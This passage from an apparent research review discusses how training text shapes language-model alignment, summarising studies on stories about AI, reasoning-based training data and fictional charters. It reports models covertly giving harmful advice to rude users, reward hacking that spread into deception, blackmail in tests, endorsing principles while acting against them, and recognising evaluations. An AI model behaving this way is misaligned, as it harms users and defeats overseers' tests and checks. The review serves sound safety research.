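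That last figure is for the mixture, so it doesn't show how much the stories contributed alone. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind AI might work as well. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the failure of the *Huckleberry Finn* approach. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's stories stated an AI character's reasons for behaving well, though the models were also larger and the tests were different.

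Including the AI's reasons also helped in training data that wasn't fiction. When the researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values. The most efficient data showed an AI giving careful advice in situations where the user, not the AI, faced an ethical problem. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests.

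### Learning from human characters

A model may also pick up habits from characters who aren't machines. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until the other person turns rude, and then slips in harmful advice while staying friendly. Afterwards the model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users, for example by recommending that someone bypass a circuit breaker. It never did so with polite users. A version trained without those 100 stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

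The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, on stories about helpful and dismissive advisers. When told not to do something, the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second set of stories swapped the animals. In ordinary chat, the model picked up the helpful advisers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive advisers' habit about 10% of the time. The pattern reversed when a prompt told the model to be dismissive.

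If this holds for artificial characters, which *Story Imprinting* did not test, the most menacing machines in fiction may have the least influence. A sphere with spinning blades has little in common with a chatbot. A courteous machine that takes good care of people and then turns on them has much more in common with one, and a loyal human secretary who embezzles might too.

### How long the effect lasts

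In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how easily later training undoes what a model has read. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the process with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

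In conversation, both versions still endorsed the charter about equally. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then picked the cheaper crew anyway. A developer who asked these models about their principles would therefore have learned very little about their behaviour.

The benefit of Anthropic's documents about the constitution was more durable and survived reinforcement learning. But the training environments rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the documents and the rewards conflicted. Commercial training can support or oppose such documents, depending on whether a task rewards honest work or an exploit. Kutasov's team doesn't expect its methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where the environment encourages it.

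*Teaching Claude Why* was optimistic about generalisation. But seven months later Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if stories and reasons generalise better than plain examples but still not far enough to rely on.

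### Imitation, rewards or a recognised test

So a model that behaves badly in a test may be imitating text, doing what its training rewarded, or reacting to having recognised the test. The evidence for imitation is good in simple settings and patchy in realistic ones. Kutasov's team rejected rewards as the cause of the blackmail partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But the training environments were meant to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence about training for ability. In OpenAI's experiment, where the rewards came from mathematics, code and similar tasks, the models improved on every conversational test except blackmail.

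Rewards and training text can also shape a model's behaviour together. In the 2025 Anthropic study, a model learned to reward hack and then began to deceive. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model kept hacking. The rewards explain the hacking, but the wider misbehaviour may have come from an association in human writing between cheating and being a bad character, which the permission may have broken.

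These results are harder to interpret because models can recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's existing misalignment tests, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes the score to the model recognising them as tests. Kutasov's team instead attributes its low blackmail rate to training on scenarios very similar to the blackmail test. Both explanations may be true, and neither is a good reason to trust the model in other situations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a better check, in which Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of tests. Such methods matter more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2.

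Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the experiment:

| Change | If the cause is imitation | If it is rewards | If it is test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove text about hostile AI before training | Misbehaviour falls | Little change | Little change |
| Remove tasks that reward exploits | Little change | Misbehaviour falls | Little change |
| Suppress the model's awareness of tests | Little change | Little change | Behaviour changes, in either direction |

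A laboratory could train four models: one with the hostile text, one with the exploitable tasks, one with both and one with neither. It could then test each model with its awareness of tests intact and with that awareness suppressed. If only the model with both misbehaved, the two causes would be working together. At $3 per processor-hour, pretraining four models the size of Tice's would cost about $240,000, which a large company could easily afford. But models that small can't do the agent work in which blackmail and sabotage appear, and pretraining four that can would cost far more.
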